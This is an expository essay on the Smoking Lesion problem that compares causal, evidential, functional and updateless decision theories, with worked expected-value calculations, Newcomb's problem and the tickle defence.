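# The Smoking Lesion and the criteria for a sensible decision theory

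## The Smoking Lesion and the theories it is used to compare

The Smoking Lesion is an imaginary decision problem in the philosophy of rational choice. In it, smoking is harmless but correlated with lung cancer. A lesion makes the people who have it like smoking, and it also gives most of them cancer, whether or not they smoke. A woman knows all this and would enjoy smoking, but she cannot find out whether she has the lesion. She must decide whether to smoke.

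Philosophers use the problem mainly to compare two theories of choice. An agent who follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) takes the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever her act cannot influence. Her smoking cannot influence the lesion, so she smokes. An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) takes the act that, treated as evidence, gives the highest expected value. Smoking is evidence of the lesion and therefore of cancer, so on the simplest version of the theory she abstains. *Egan and Agents* notes that writers on the subject usually count medical cases of this type in favour of CDT, and are more confident about them than about the better-known Newcomb's problem. But some newer theories also recommend smoking, even though they disagree with CDT on other problems. It is therefore not obvious how much this recommendation counts in a theory's favour, or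 how much we can learn from the case about theories that all make it.

### The case and its sources

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with numbers. An arterial lesion makes those who have it love smoking. In 99% of them it also brings on a lung cancer that always kills, and 1% of people without the lesion get the same cancer. The agent can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, however soon she dies, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. (The dollars stand for units of value, so nothing hangs on her attitude to money.)

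The lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer, and neither of these causes the other. It also *screens off* smoking from cancer, which means that once we know whether someone has the lesion, learning whether she smokes does not change our estimate of her chance of cancer. Across the population, though, smokers get cancer far more often than abstainers because they are more likely to have the lesion.

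The statistician Ronald Fisher seriously proposed such a cause, suggesting that a person's genes might lead to both smoking and cancer. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work out the choice a smoker would face if he had been right, but they caution that smoking is the better choice only because the story stipulates that it does not cause cancer. Suppose the agent has some doubt about this, and that smoking is certain to kill her if it does cause cancer. If she values the pleasure of smoking at 1,000 and her life at 1,000,000, she should smoke only if she thinks the probability that smoking causes cancer is below one in a thousand. CDT gives the same answer, since her act has no influence on whether smoking causes cancer. So she should smoke only if she is almost certain that it does not cause cancer, and ordinary people may be reluctant to smoke in the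 story only because they don't believe the stipulation.

In philosophy the pattern goes back to a case in Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on Newcomb's problem. In Schmidtz and Wright's retelling, Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease whose genes also incline people towards academic life, and Tom did not. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that if he chooses athletics he is less likely to be Stu's son, and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, because nothing Joe does can affect who his father is.

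The Smoking Lesion came later, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to Brian Skyrms's 1980 book. They cite Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) for the judgement that CDT does better than EDT on the problem. They say Gibbard and Harper also held that a rational agent must answer this problem and Newcomb's in matching ways. David Lewis's 1981 paper on causal decision theory supplied the complaint against EDT that critics still repeat, and a general form of the causal formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* groups the many later variants as "medical Newcomb problems", in which a condition and an attractive behaviour share a cause.

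### Two ways of weighing what the act cannot change

Under both theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

Everyone agrees that the probabilities must depend on the act in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. The dispute is over whether the probabilities should reflect only the act's influence, or also the evidence the act provides about things it does not influence.

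Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put the two theories in a common notation that isolates the disagreement. Let A be an act, and let K stand for a possible state of the factors that the act cannot influence. Write u(A, K) for the expected value of doing A when K holds. Then

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where each sum runs over all the possible K. P(K | A) is the probability of K on the supposition that the agent does A, and P(K) is her probability for K before she takes her act into account. That is the whole difference. The factors that the act *can* influence sit inside u(A, K), and both theories handle them in the same way: for each K, the agent asks how likely each downstream result is given K and A, and weights its value accordingly. (P(K | A) is by definition P(K and A) divided by P(A), so it exists only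 if the agent gives some probability to doing A.)

The letters V and U come from Gibbard and Harper, who called V the *value* of an act, meaning its value as news, and U its *utility*, meaning how effective it is at getting the agent what she wants. According to the encyclopedia, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if I were to take this act, that would happen" in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal and made it public. Skyrms used the K's instead of conditionals. Lewis's K's are hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does.

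These versions of CDT differ, though Lewis thought the differences were "mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz recalls in *Letters from Long Ago* that he found this view too ecumenical when he was a young adherent of the theory. Gallow sides more with Lewis in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, and proves that the formulas agree given certain assumptions, chiefly that there is a fact about what would happen, or at least about what the chances would be, if the agent took each act. The lesion case as stated meets those assumptions, so one formula can represent all the versions here.

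### The calculation for the lesion

The worked example counts cancer as a loss of 1,000,000 rather than its absence as a gain. This lowers every total by the same amount, so no comparison changes. Smoking is still worth 1,000.

The relevant K's are *lesion* and *no lesion*. (Strictly, smoking does not influence the cancer either, so a full K would specify that as well. Because the lesion screens off smoking from cancer, the shorter list gives the same totals.) An agent with the lesion has a 99% chance of cancer, an expected loss of 990,000, and an agent without it has a 1% chance, an expected loss of 10,000. Adding the pleasure of smoking gives u(A, K) for each combination:

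| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −989,000 | −9,000 |
| Abstain | −990,000 | −10,000 |

The story does not fix how strongly smoking indicates the lesion, so the example needs a further assumption. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, that four in five of those people smoke, and that one in five of the others do. Then out of every hundred people forty smoke and have the lesion and ten smoke without it, so P(lesion | smoke) = 0.8. By the same count P(lesion | abstain) = 0.2. Suppose too that the agent regards herself as a typical member of this population. (Whether someone in the middle of deliberating could regard her own act in this way is a real question about the case.)

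EDT weights the columns by the probabilities conditional on each act:

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−989,000) + 0.2 × (−9,000) = −793,000

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−990,000) + 0.8 × (−10,000) = −206,000

Abstaining comes out ahead by 587,000. CDT uses the prior probability of 0.5 in both rows:

U(smoke) = 0.5 × (−989,000) + 0.5 × (−9,000) = −499,000

U(abstain) = 0.5 × (−990,000) + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −500,000

Here smoking is better by 1,000, the value of the pleasure. This difference does not depend on the prior of 0.5, because smoking is better by 1,000 in each column and would be under any weighting that is the same for both rows.

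EDT's verdict, by contrast, depends on the correlation. Payoffs are 980,000 lower in the other column than in the healthy one, so smoking has the higher V only if P(lesion | smoke) exceeds P(lesion | abstain) by less than about 0.001. With stakes this lopsided, even a barely detectable correlation makes an EDT agent give up a pleasure that she knows to be harmless.

EDT's numbers are correct. In this population abstainers do fare better on average than smokers, by 587,000, and someone who learned only that the agent had abstained would be right to expect her to do well. The objection to EDT is that it recommends choosing an act *because* it would be good news. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes CDT as advice to improve the world one is in and EDT as advice to give oneself good news about it. Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as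 rational" because an agent who follows it arranges to receive good news about things she cannot control.

Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT but fairly state a reply in its defense. To know how well off you would be if you did A, you need to consider only the worlds in which you do A, and the probability of K in those worlds is P(K | A). Seen this way, leaving out the evidence seems odd. The lesion case makes the reply hard to accept, because the evidence concerns a fact about the agent's body that her choice cannot change.

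### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the other case that recurs throughout this literature, and Nozick's 1969 essay introduced it to philosophers. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A highly reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. If it predicted one-boxing, the opaque box holds the million; otherwise the box is empty. The agent knows all of this when she chooses.

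| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The prediction lies in the past, so it plays the part that the lesion played: it is the K that her act cannot influence. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate, in the sense that whichever act the agent takes, the probability is 0.99 that the predictor foresaw it. Then

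V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and an EDT agent takes one box. For CDT, let p be the agent's prior probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000p, and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing wins by 1,000 at any value of p, for the same reason that smoking did.

The meaning of "99% accurate" matters. Schmidtz and Wright, following Isaac Levi, point out that a natural reading of a predictor's track record is the probability that people one-box given that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, rather than the probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing given that they one-box. These probabilities can differ greatly. If the predictor foresees one-boxing in only one player out of a hundred, and 99% of the predictions of each kind are right, then only half of all one-boxers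 find the million. EDT still favours one box with those figures, but the example shows why the description of the problem has to include conditional probabilities.

CDT's case for two-boxing needs more than *dominance*, the principle that an act is better if its row of the table beats the other in every column. The student who would not study argued from dominance too, and he was wrong. Schmidtz and Wright also draw a second table for Newcomb's problem, with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays 1,000,000 and 0, two-boxing pays 1,000 and 1,001,000, and neither row dominates. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, EDT and CDT differ over which table to use. EDT requires the columns to be *probabilistically* independent of the act, and the second table qualifies because the predictor is 99% likely to be correct either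 way. CDT requires them to be *causally* independent, and the first table qualifies because the prediction has already been made.

An ambiguity in ordinary speech contributes to the disagreement. Suppose an agent facing a perfect predictor has two-boxed and left with $1,000. It seems true that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire. It also seems true that if she had taken one box, the prediction would still have been two-boxing and she would have left with nothing. Gallow observes that many people can hear both as true, and that causal decision theorists need the second reading, on which the prediction stays fixed. Several newer theories start from the idea that deliberation should also consider the first reading, at least when what varies with the choice is a prediction of it.

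### Theories that evaluate a procedure or a policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out *timeless decision theory* (TDT) in 2010. Under TDT, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the computation that her deliberation carries out, and therefore its output wherever else that computation is run. Yudkowsky argued that someone could consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion case.

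*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the later version that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. Its adherent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" She one-boxes because an accurate prediction of her choice depends on that output, and she smokes because the lesion does not. Isaacs and Levinstein explain that, in the notation above, FDT keeps CDT's formula but changes what belongs in K, so that the agent holds fixed only what her decision *procedure* does not influence, in a sense of influence broader than causation.

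An *updateless* theory evaluates policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent picks the best policy from her initial standpoint and follows it whatever she learns later. Wei Dai proposed such a theory in 2009, and Christopher Meacham proposed a closely related one, *cohesive decision theory*, in academic philosophy in 2010. On Isaacs and Levinstein's summary of Meacham's theory, an agent should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life, before anyone made any predictions about her. In Newcomb's problem, she would have wanted to bind herself to one-boxing, since that would have made it very likely that the million was in the box. So she takes one box because the act fits that earlier plan, not because of its value as good news.

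## What agreement with causal decision theory on one case shows

In an online discussion of the Smoking Lesion, two participants disagreed about whether TDT recommends smoking. The one who thought it does argued roughly that if someone intervened from outside to change every decision to smoke into a decision to abstain, nobody's risk of cancer would change, so an agent who follows TDT has no reason to abstain. The other, who believed that any sensible theory must treat the case like Newcomb's problem, replied that the story doesn't guarantee this. We learn only that people who choose to smoke turn out to have the lesion and people who abstain turn out not to.

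The defender of smoking then conceded that the story might allow a version in which a different choice would have meant a different brain, and so no lesion. But in that version TDT would abstain exactly when CDT did, because nothing in it depends on the agent's decision in the purely logical way that a prediction does. That arguably made this version of the problem "quite uninteresting".

The remark is about a version of the problem, and TDT comes out of it neither better nor worse. Still, it is easy to turn it into a complaint about the theory: if TDT only repeats what CDT already recommends, why bother with it? The complaint runs together three claims:

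- The case cannot help anyone choose between TDT and CDT.
- TDT adds nothing to CDT.
- TDT earns no support by recommending smoking.

If two theories agree on a case, it follows that the case cannot help us choose between them. It does not follow that either theory is redundant, or that neither deserves credit for the verdict. (The same points apply to FDT, which gives TDT's verdicts on both the lesion case and Newcomb's problem.)

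### Which theories the case can separate

Philosophers have often found Newcomb-like problems interesting because theories disagree about them. Neal (2026) reports in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that José Luis Bermúdez counts such a problem as interesting only if EDT and CDT give conflicting recommendations, and that Arif Ahmed also regards the conflict as essential. Both want a diagnostic case, which is one where the theories being compared give different verdicts.

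Whether a case is diagnostic depends on its numbers as well as its story. Neal does not ask for a near-perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, only for one good enough that EDT recommends taking one box. With the usual payoffs this is a very low bar. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever act the agent takes, then

V(one box) = 1,000,000 × R

V(both boxes) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × R

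and one-boxing comes out ahead only if R is above 0.5005. At an accuracy of 0.5004, EDT and FDT both join CDT in recommending two boxes. We could tell the same story about the boxes and the predictor, but the case would no longer separate any of the three theories.

When EDT and CDT were the only theories under discussion, it made sense to call a problem interesting or uninteresting without saying more. With a third theory, we have to say which theories we are comparing. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an early outline of TDT, lists Newcomb's problem among the cases where CDT fails and the Smoking Lesion among those where EDT fails. The Smoking Lesion was therefore included as a problem for EDT, and its failure to distinguish TDT from CDT is no objection to that use.

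The post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* makes a similar point about a different pair of theories. It argues that cancer is correlated with *enjoying* smoking, which the agent already knows she does, so the act of smoking gives her no further evidence of cancer and EDT probably recommends smoking too. The post concludes that critics of EDT should find a better example, not that EDT and CDT are the same theory. Ideally, the example would involve no prediction of the agent's act and no hidden assumption about how well she knows herself. This seems the right response to finding that a case doesn't distinguish two theories.

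### Agreement at one point and agreement everywhere

Agreement with CDT on one case is very weak evidence that TDT or FDT adds nothing to CDT. We can think of a theory as a function that takes a decision problem and returns a verdict. If there are ten problems, including the lesion case, and each has two possible verdicts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such functions. Half of them agree with CDT on the lesion case, but only one agrees with it on all ten.

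Adding Newcomb's problem to the lesion case gives four possible pairs of answers:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking Lesion | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Two-box | Smoke | CDT |
| One-box | Abstain | Simple EDT |
| One-box | Smoke | FDT, TDT |
| Two-box | Abstain | None of these |

No view discussed here gives the last pair of answers, and it is hard to see what would motivate it. An agent who gave these answers would forgo the pleasure of smoking to avoid evidence that she has an arterial lesion, but would ignore similar evidence about whether she will get a million dollars.

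Giving the same answer on one case doesn't make one theory a copy of another. FDT agrees with CDT on the smoking lesion and with simple EDT on Newcomb's problem, but it can't be a copy of both theories, because they disagree with each other on both cases.

FDT and CDT also disagree on some cases that closely resemble the Smoking Lesion. Suppose that before the agent was born, a malicious predictor worked out how she would one day reason about smoking, and gave her the lesion if and only if he predicted that she would smoke. He is right four times in five, whether or not she smokes. The payoffs and conditional probabilities are the same as in the original example. CDT still recommends smoking. But the lesion now depends on a prediction of her decision, so FDT uses the same weights as EDT and recommends abstaining. Since CDT and FDT agree on the original case, payoffs and correlations alone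 don't determine whether the two theories agree.

Even a decision theory's answers to two problems don't show whether it is a good theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet, to show that a bad rule can do well in isolated cases. If we call the acts in Newcomb's problem "one-box" and "two-box", and those in the lesion case "light up" and "refrain", this rule gives the same answers as FDT in both cases.

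A more sensible rival to FDT is a patchwork of CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person could in principle do better by switching between the two at the right moments than by following either alone. Someone who used EDT whenever there was a predictor and CDT whenever there was a lesion would one-box and smoke. To distinguish FDT from every such patchwork, we need a problem on which CDT and EDT agree and FDT disagrees with both.

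Parfit's Hitchhiker is such a problem. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she foresees that he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is safely in town, paying gains him nothing, and both CDT and EDT recommend that he keep his money. FDT recommends paying, because her prediction depended on what his decision procedure would recommend in town. No amount of switching between CDT and EDT produces that verdict. So FDT does add something to CDT, whether or not the addition is an improvement. (A theory that agreed with CDT on every problem would be harder to tell apart from it, though it might still give different reasons.)

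### How a shared verdict can earn support

Suppose we treat the judgement that the agent should smoke as evidence about which theory is correct. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly this evidence favours one theory over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first theory is correct, divided by its probability if the second is. To update, we multiply our prior odds on the two theories by this ratio.

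Let J be the fact that most people who understand the case judge that she should smoke. If the correct theory recommends smoking, we would expect J, so we can give it a probability of 0.9. If the correct theory recommends abstaining, their judgment is a common mistake, and we might give J a probability of 0.3. These figures and the starting probabilities below are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

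| | Before J | Probability of J | Product | After J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Simple EDT | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| FDT | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.66. CDT is still twice as probable as FDT, because the likelihood ratio between them is 0.9/0.9, or 1. But FDT has risen from 0.20 to 0.27 at the expense of EDT, because the likelihood ratio of FDT to EDT is 3. So FDT earns some support from a verdict it shares with CDT, unless we had already ruled EDT out, in which case J would leave the probabilities of CDT and FDT unchanged.

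The strength of the support depends on the ratio of 0.9 to 0.3. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* describes intuitions about the original Newcomb's problem as notoriously divided. If writers are right to be more confident about medical cases, the lesion judgement is better evidence than any intuition about Newcomb's problem. But people may favour smoking because they picture an agent who can feel her own craving and learns nothing new by giving in to it. If so, they might make the same judgement even if simple EDT were correct, and the ratio would be closer to 1. J is also no evidence against the more elaborate versions of EDT that recommend smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that such versions exist and that they also recommend two-boxing.

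The advocates of TDT had the lesion case in mind when they developed the theory. This does not affect the likelihoods, since a theory makes J just as probable whether or not it was built to fit J. It may affect the starting probabilities, because we should be wary of a theory that needs a new clause for every awkward case. FDT's defenders reply that it gets both answers from one rule, and if so, it should have a higher starting probability than the patchwork does.

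Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. They accept Lewis's complaint about EDT but deny that Newcomb's problem demonstrates it, because FDT and cohesive decision theory also recommend one-boxing. If one-boxing were a mistake, it would count against all three theories, and we would still need another case to show what was wrong with EDT in particular. Similarly, if smoking is right in the Smoking Lesion, we still don't know whether it is right because the *act* has no influence on the lesion, as CDT holds, or because the *decision procedure* has none, as FDT holds.

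More cases of the same type would not help decide between CDT and TDT. Critics of EDT have proposed a cosmological one, in which there is either a single universe or a multiverse. Which one is real slightly affects how brains work, making people in a single universe more likely to give all their money to strangers. An agent might care more about there being only one universe than about her money, perhaps because she thinks a multiverse would contain infinite suffering. Simple EDT recommends that she give the money away, while CDT, TDT and updateless theories all recommend that she keep it. Some people will find EDT's recommendation here even harder to accept than its recommendation about smoking. But CDT and TDT agree on this case too, so the likelihood ratio between them is again 1.

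### Whether a new theory ought to agree with CDT here

Some supporters of timeless reasoning think a new theory must agree with CDT on the lesion case. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* presents TDT as an extension of the causal networks that causal decision theorists use. TDT gives "the causal answer" in Solomon's Problem, a relative of the lesion case. An informal proposal by other writers goes further and calls timeless reasoning a *conservative extension* of CDT. In logic, a conservative extension of a theory adds new vocabulary and new theorems but proves nothing new that can be stated in the old vocabulary.

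The proposal sorts decisions into groups. Two decisions belong to the same group if the agents making them would choose alike whenever they had the same beliefs. An agent then chooses the act that would have the best effects if it were chosen in every decision in her group. In Newcomb's problem, the group contains her own choice and the predictor's simulation of it, so she compares one-boxing in both with two-boxing in both, and takes one box. In the lesion case, the group contains only her own choice, because a lesion does not reason. The rule is then the same as CDT's, so she smokes.

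This design is attractive because the new theory departs from CDT only where there is a second instance of the agent's decision. But "conservative" is too strong a word for it, since CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the new theory contradicts that. A theory that agreed with CDT wherever CDT gives a verdict would not help someone who wants to one-box. The requirement must therefore be that a new theory should agree with CDT wherever CDT is *right*, and we need a way to tell where that is.

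Yudkowsky and Soares observe that CDT, EDT and FDT all agree in simple settings, where things correlate with the agent's act if and only if the act causes them. A student deciding whether to study for an exam is in such a setting, and a new theory that advised against studying would be hard to defend. But the Smoking Lesion is not a simple setting, because cancer correlates with smoking and smoking does not cause it. EDT gets the simple settings right and still recommends abstaining. A requirement to agree with CDT would have to cover every problem without copies or predictors to include the lesion case, and a defender of EDT does not accept that CDT is right about all of those.

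The thought experiment about changing people's decisions from outside might seem to settle the matter independently. In the earlier example, fifty of a hundred people have the lesion, and about fifty get cancer. If we make all fifty smokers abstain, about fifty people still get cancer, and fifty people lose a pleasure worth 1,000 each. In Newcomb's problem, if we turn every two-boxer into a one-boxer and the predictor's simulations reflect the change, the predictor fills the boxes with money. So CDT looks right about the Smoking Lesion and wrong about Newcomb's problem.

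A consistent defender of EDT can answer that she cares about what is probably true if she herself chooses to abstain, not what would happen if someone intervened to change her choice. If she ignored the evidence her own choice provides because such an intervention would leave the lesion in place, she would be judging acts only by what they cause. She and the causal decision theorist disagree about whether to judge acts that way.

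So the argument from conservative extension presupposes that CDT is right about the lesion case. It may well be, but we need some other reason to think so, and for most people that reason is probably the judgement J. For them, FDT's agreement with CDT adds no further support. Someone who has already raised their probability for FDT from 0.20 to 0.27 because it fits J should not raise it again because FDT preserves what CDT got right.

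## How different theories arrive at the verdict to smoke

CDT, FDT and some versions of EDT recommend smoking in the Smoking Lesion. In each calculation, the lesion is equally probable whether the agent smokes or abstains, so the two options differ only in the pleasure of smoking. But the theories hold that probability fixed for different reasons, and only some of those reasons also support two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

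### Cutting the link between the lesion and the act

Many causal decision theorists now use *causal graphs*, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the graph for the lesion case, one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer. No arrow connects smoking and cancer. We can then write the probability of any combination of the three facts as a product:

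P(lesion, act, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(act | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

To find the effects of smoking, we *intervene* on the act. This means deleting the arrow that leads into it, dropping the middle factor from the product, and setting the act to "smoke". In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the result is do(smoke). Without the middle factor, the act carries no information about the lesion, whose probability stays at 0.5. So

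P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

and P(cancer | do(abstain)) is also 0.5. The ordinary conditional probabilities, which keep the arrow, are 0.794 for smokers and 0.206 for abstainers. Under the intervention the risk of cancer is the same either way, so smoking is better by 1,000, as in the earlier calculation for CDT.

In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that, with this tool, EDT and CDT could calculate expected value the same way, weighting outcomes by conditional probabilities. The two theories would differ only in whether they condition on the act as an ordinary event or on an intervention that brings it about. Wolfgang Schwarz raises three objections to this proposal in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*.

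One problem with conditioning on interventions is that there may be none. In the technical sense, an intervention is a cause of the act that is independent of the other causes in the graph, as when an experimenter pays randomly chosen people to take a drug. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's character completely determines her choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because he knows her character imperfectly. Nothing independent of her character causes her to take one box, so there is no intervention to condition on. She still has a decision to make, just as a robot would, and a decision theory should be able to provide a recommendation for her.

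Even where interventions exist, they may be the wrong events to consider. Perhaps the only thing that ever makes someone act out of character is a random electrical fluctuation in her muscles. This would count as an intervention, but she has no control over it, so supposing that it occurs is an odd way to evaluate her options.

Schwarz takes the remaining objection from work by Reuben Stern. Suppose that an agent is unsure which of two causal hypotheses is true and gives each a probability of 0.5. On one hypothesis, an intervention that makes her smoke has a 0.9 chance of occurring, and a good outcome also has a 0.9 chance. On the other, both chances are 0.1. Each hypothesis treats the intervention and the outcome as independent. But if she learns that the intervention occurred, the first hypothesis becomes 0.9 probable, and the probability of a good outcome rises from 0.5 to

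0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

When the agent conditions on the intervention, it looks like a way to get the good outcome, even though she is certain that it doesn't affect that outcome.

Stern weights each causal hypothesis by its probability before the act, which keeps the probability of a good outcome at 0.5. Schwarz argues that this makes interventions unnecessary. We can treat "she has the lesion" and "she does not" as two causal hypotheses, give each its prior weight of 0.5, and use ordinary conditional probabilities within each. Lewis and Skyrms already had this formula.

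These objections apply to one explanation of CDT's verdict on the lesion case, that the agent literally intervenes on her own act, and don't threaten the verdict itself. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, notes that do(smoke) is better understood as an operation on the graph than as a proposition anyone could condition on. The first two objections are then much weaker, because the operation doesn't require any special event to occur. But we also lose a possible argument for CDT, because cutting an arrow in a diagram doesn't by itself explain why an agent should ignore the evidence her act provides.

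### Setting the output of the decision procedure

FDT makes the same kind of cut, but further back. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, and x whatever she has observed. With V standing for the value of the outcome and E for its expectation, Yudkowsky and Soares write the two theories as

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(act = a), x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

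where "argmaxₐ" means the act a that makes the following expression largest. CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act. FDT intervenes on a variable that stands for the result of the calculation she is carrying out. The formula mentions itself, but this is harmless, because she can have a variable for the result without yet knowing its value. She observes nothing relevant in either of our two problems, so we can ignore x.

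The graph needs an arrow from the calculation's output to everything that depends on it, including things that the agent's act does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence* and illustrate it with calculators. If two calculators both work out 6288 + 1048, they will both show 7336, although neither affects the other, because both displays depend on the same sum. If two calculators both happen to be pink, neither one's colour depends on the other. An accurate predictor of the agent's choice is like a second calculator working on the same sum. The lesion doesn't calculate what she will decide, so under FDT its correlation with her smoking is merely statistical.

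In the lesion case, the only arrow from the output leads to the act. The probability of the lesion is 0.5 whichever output occurs, so the calculation is the same as CDT's and smoking comes out ahead by 1,000.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the output to both the act and the prediction, so changing the output also changes the probability that the opaque box is full. That probability is 0.99 if the output is "one-box" and 0.01 if it is "two-box". EDT uses the same probabilities, so the values are again 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, and FDT recommends taking one box.

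An FDT agent can see that she will take one box, so she can be 99% sure that the million is there. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she doesn't take the other box as well because, when she considers taking both, she has to suppose that her procedure produced a different output. In that case, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left out the million. She doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

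(In their fuller model of the lesion case, the agent cannot tell whether she has the preferences that the lesion produces. The output she is considering controls her act only if she does have them, so the gain from smoking is p × 1,000, where p is the probability of the lesion. With p at 0.5 this is 500, and she still smokes.)

These calculations start from a given graph. Researchers have methods for inferring causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a comparable method for subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The agent must also suppose that a fixed calculation had a different result, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. There is no satisfactory general account of how to reason from such suppositions.

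The gap is much more serious for one of FDT's two verdicts than for the other. In the lesion case nothing except the act depends on the output, so we hardly need a theory of impossible suppositions to see what would follow from a different one. The argument for one-boxing relies entirely on the claim that the prediction would have been different too. (Some critics deny that the two problems deserve different graphs in the first place.)

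### Conditioning on the felt desire

A defender of EDT can recommend smoking without removing any arrows from a causal graph. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and an agent can presumably feel whether she wants to. This feeling, or "tickle", is evidence about the lesion before she decides. According to the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion once she has taken the feeling into account.

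Let D be the desire to smoke. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion have D, as do 10% of people without it. Suppose also that seven in eight people with D smoke and one in eight people without D smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. These assumptions reproduce the rates in the basic example, in which four in five people with the lesion smoke and one in five of the others do. In a population of 800 we get:

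| | Smoke, lesion | Smoke, no lesion | Abstain, lesion | Abstain, no lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 315 | 35 | 45 | 5 |
| No desire | 5 | 45 | 35 | 315 |

Among people with the desire, 315 of the 350 smokers have the lesion, and so do 45 of the 50 abstainers. Therefore

P(lesion | smoke, D) = P(lesion | abstain, D) = 0.9

An agent who notices the desire and follows EDT then calculates

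V(smoke) = 0.9 × (−989,000) + 0.1 × (−9,000) = −891,000

V(abstain) = 0.9 × (−990,000) + 0.1 × (−10,000) = −892,000

She has had very bad news, but she got it from her craving, and abstaining won't improve it. Smoking is better by exactly 1,000.

The same thing happens with any numbers, provided that the lesion affects smoking only through the desire. By Bayes's theorem,

P(lesion | smoke, D) = P(lesion | D) × P(smoke | lesion, D) / P(smoke | D)

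If the lesion makes no difference to whether people with the desire smoke, the last two probabilities are equal and cancel out, leaving P(lesion | D). The calculation for abstaining gives the same result. Vassend's causal explanation is that the tickle lies on the path from the hidden cause to smoking, so conditioning on it removes the misleading correlation, as conditioning on the hidden cause would.

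With stakes this lopsided, though, the desire has to screen off the act from the lesion almost perfectly. Suppose that among people with the desire, 88% of those who have the lesion smoke and 87% of those who don't have it smoke. Then P(lesion | smoke, D) is about 0.901 and P(lesion | abstain, D) is about 0.893. This difference of less than one percentage point lowers the expected value of smoking by about 8,300, far more than the pleasure is worth, so EDT again recommends abstaining. The agent therefore needs more than a fairly good idea of her desires. The defence fails if the lesion also slightly weakens her resolve in a way she can't detect.

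### Extending the defence to Newcomb's problem

Eells extended his argument beyond cravings. He thought a hidden factor can influence a deliberate choice only through the beliefs and desires from which the agent reasons. If she knows what these are, she learns nothing more about the hidden factor from her act. A *metatickle* is the evidence an agent gets by observing her own beliefs, desires and reasoning. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes his claim that EDT gives the correct recommendations to a decision maker who properly "monitors" his own deliberation.

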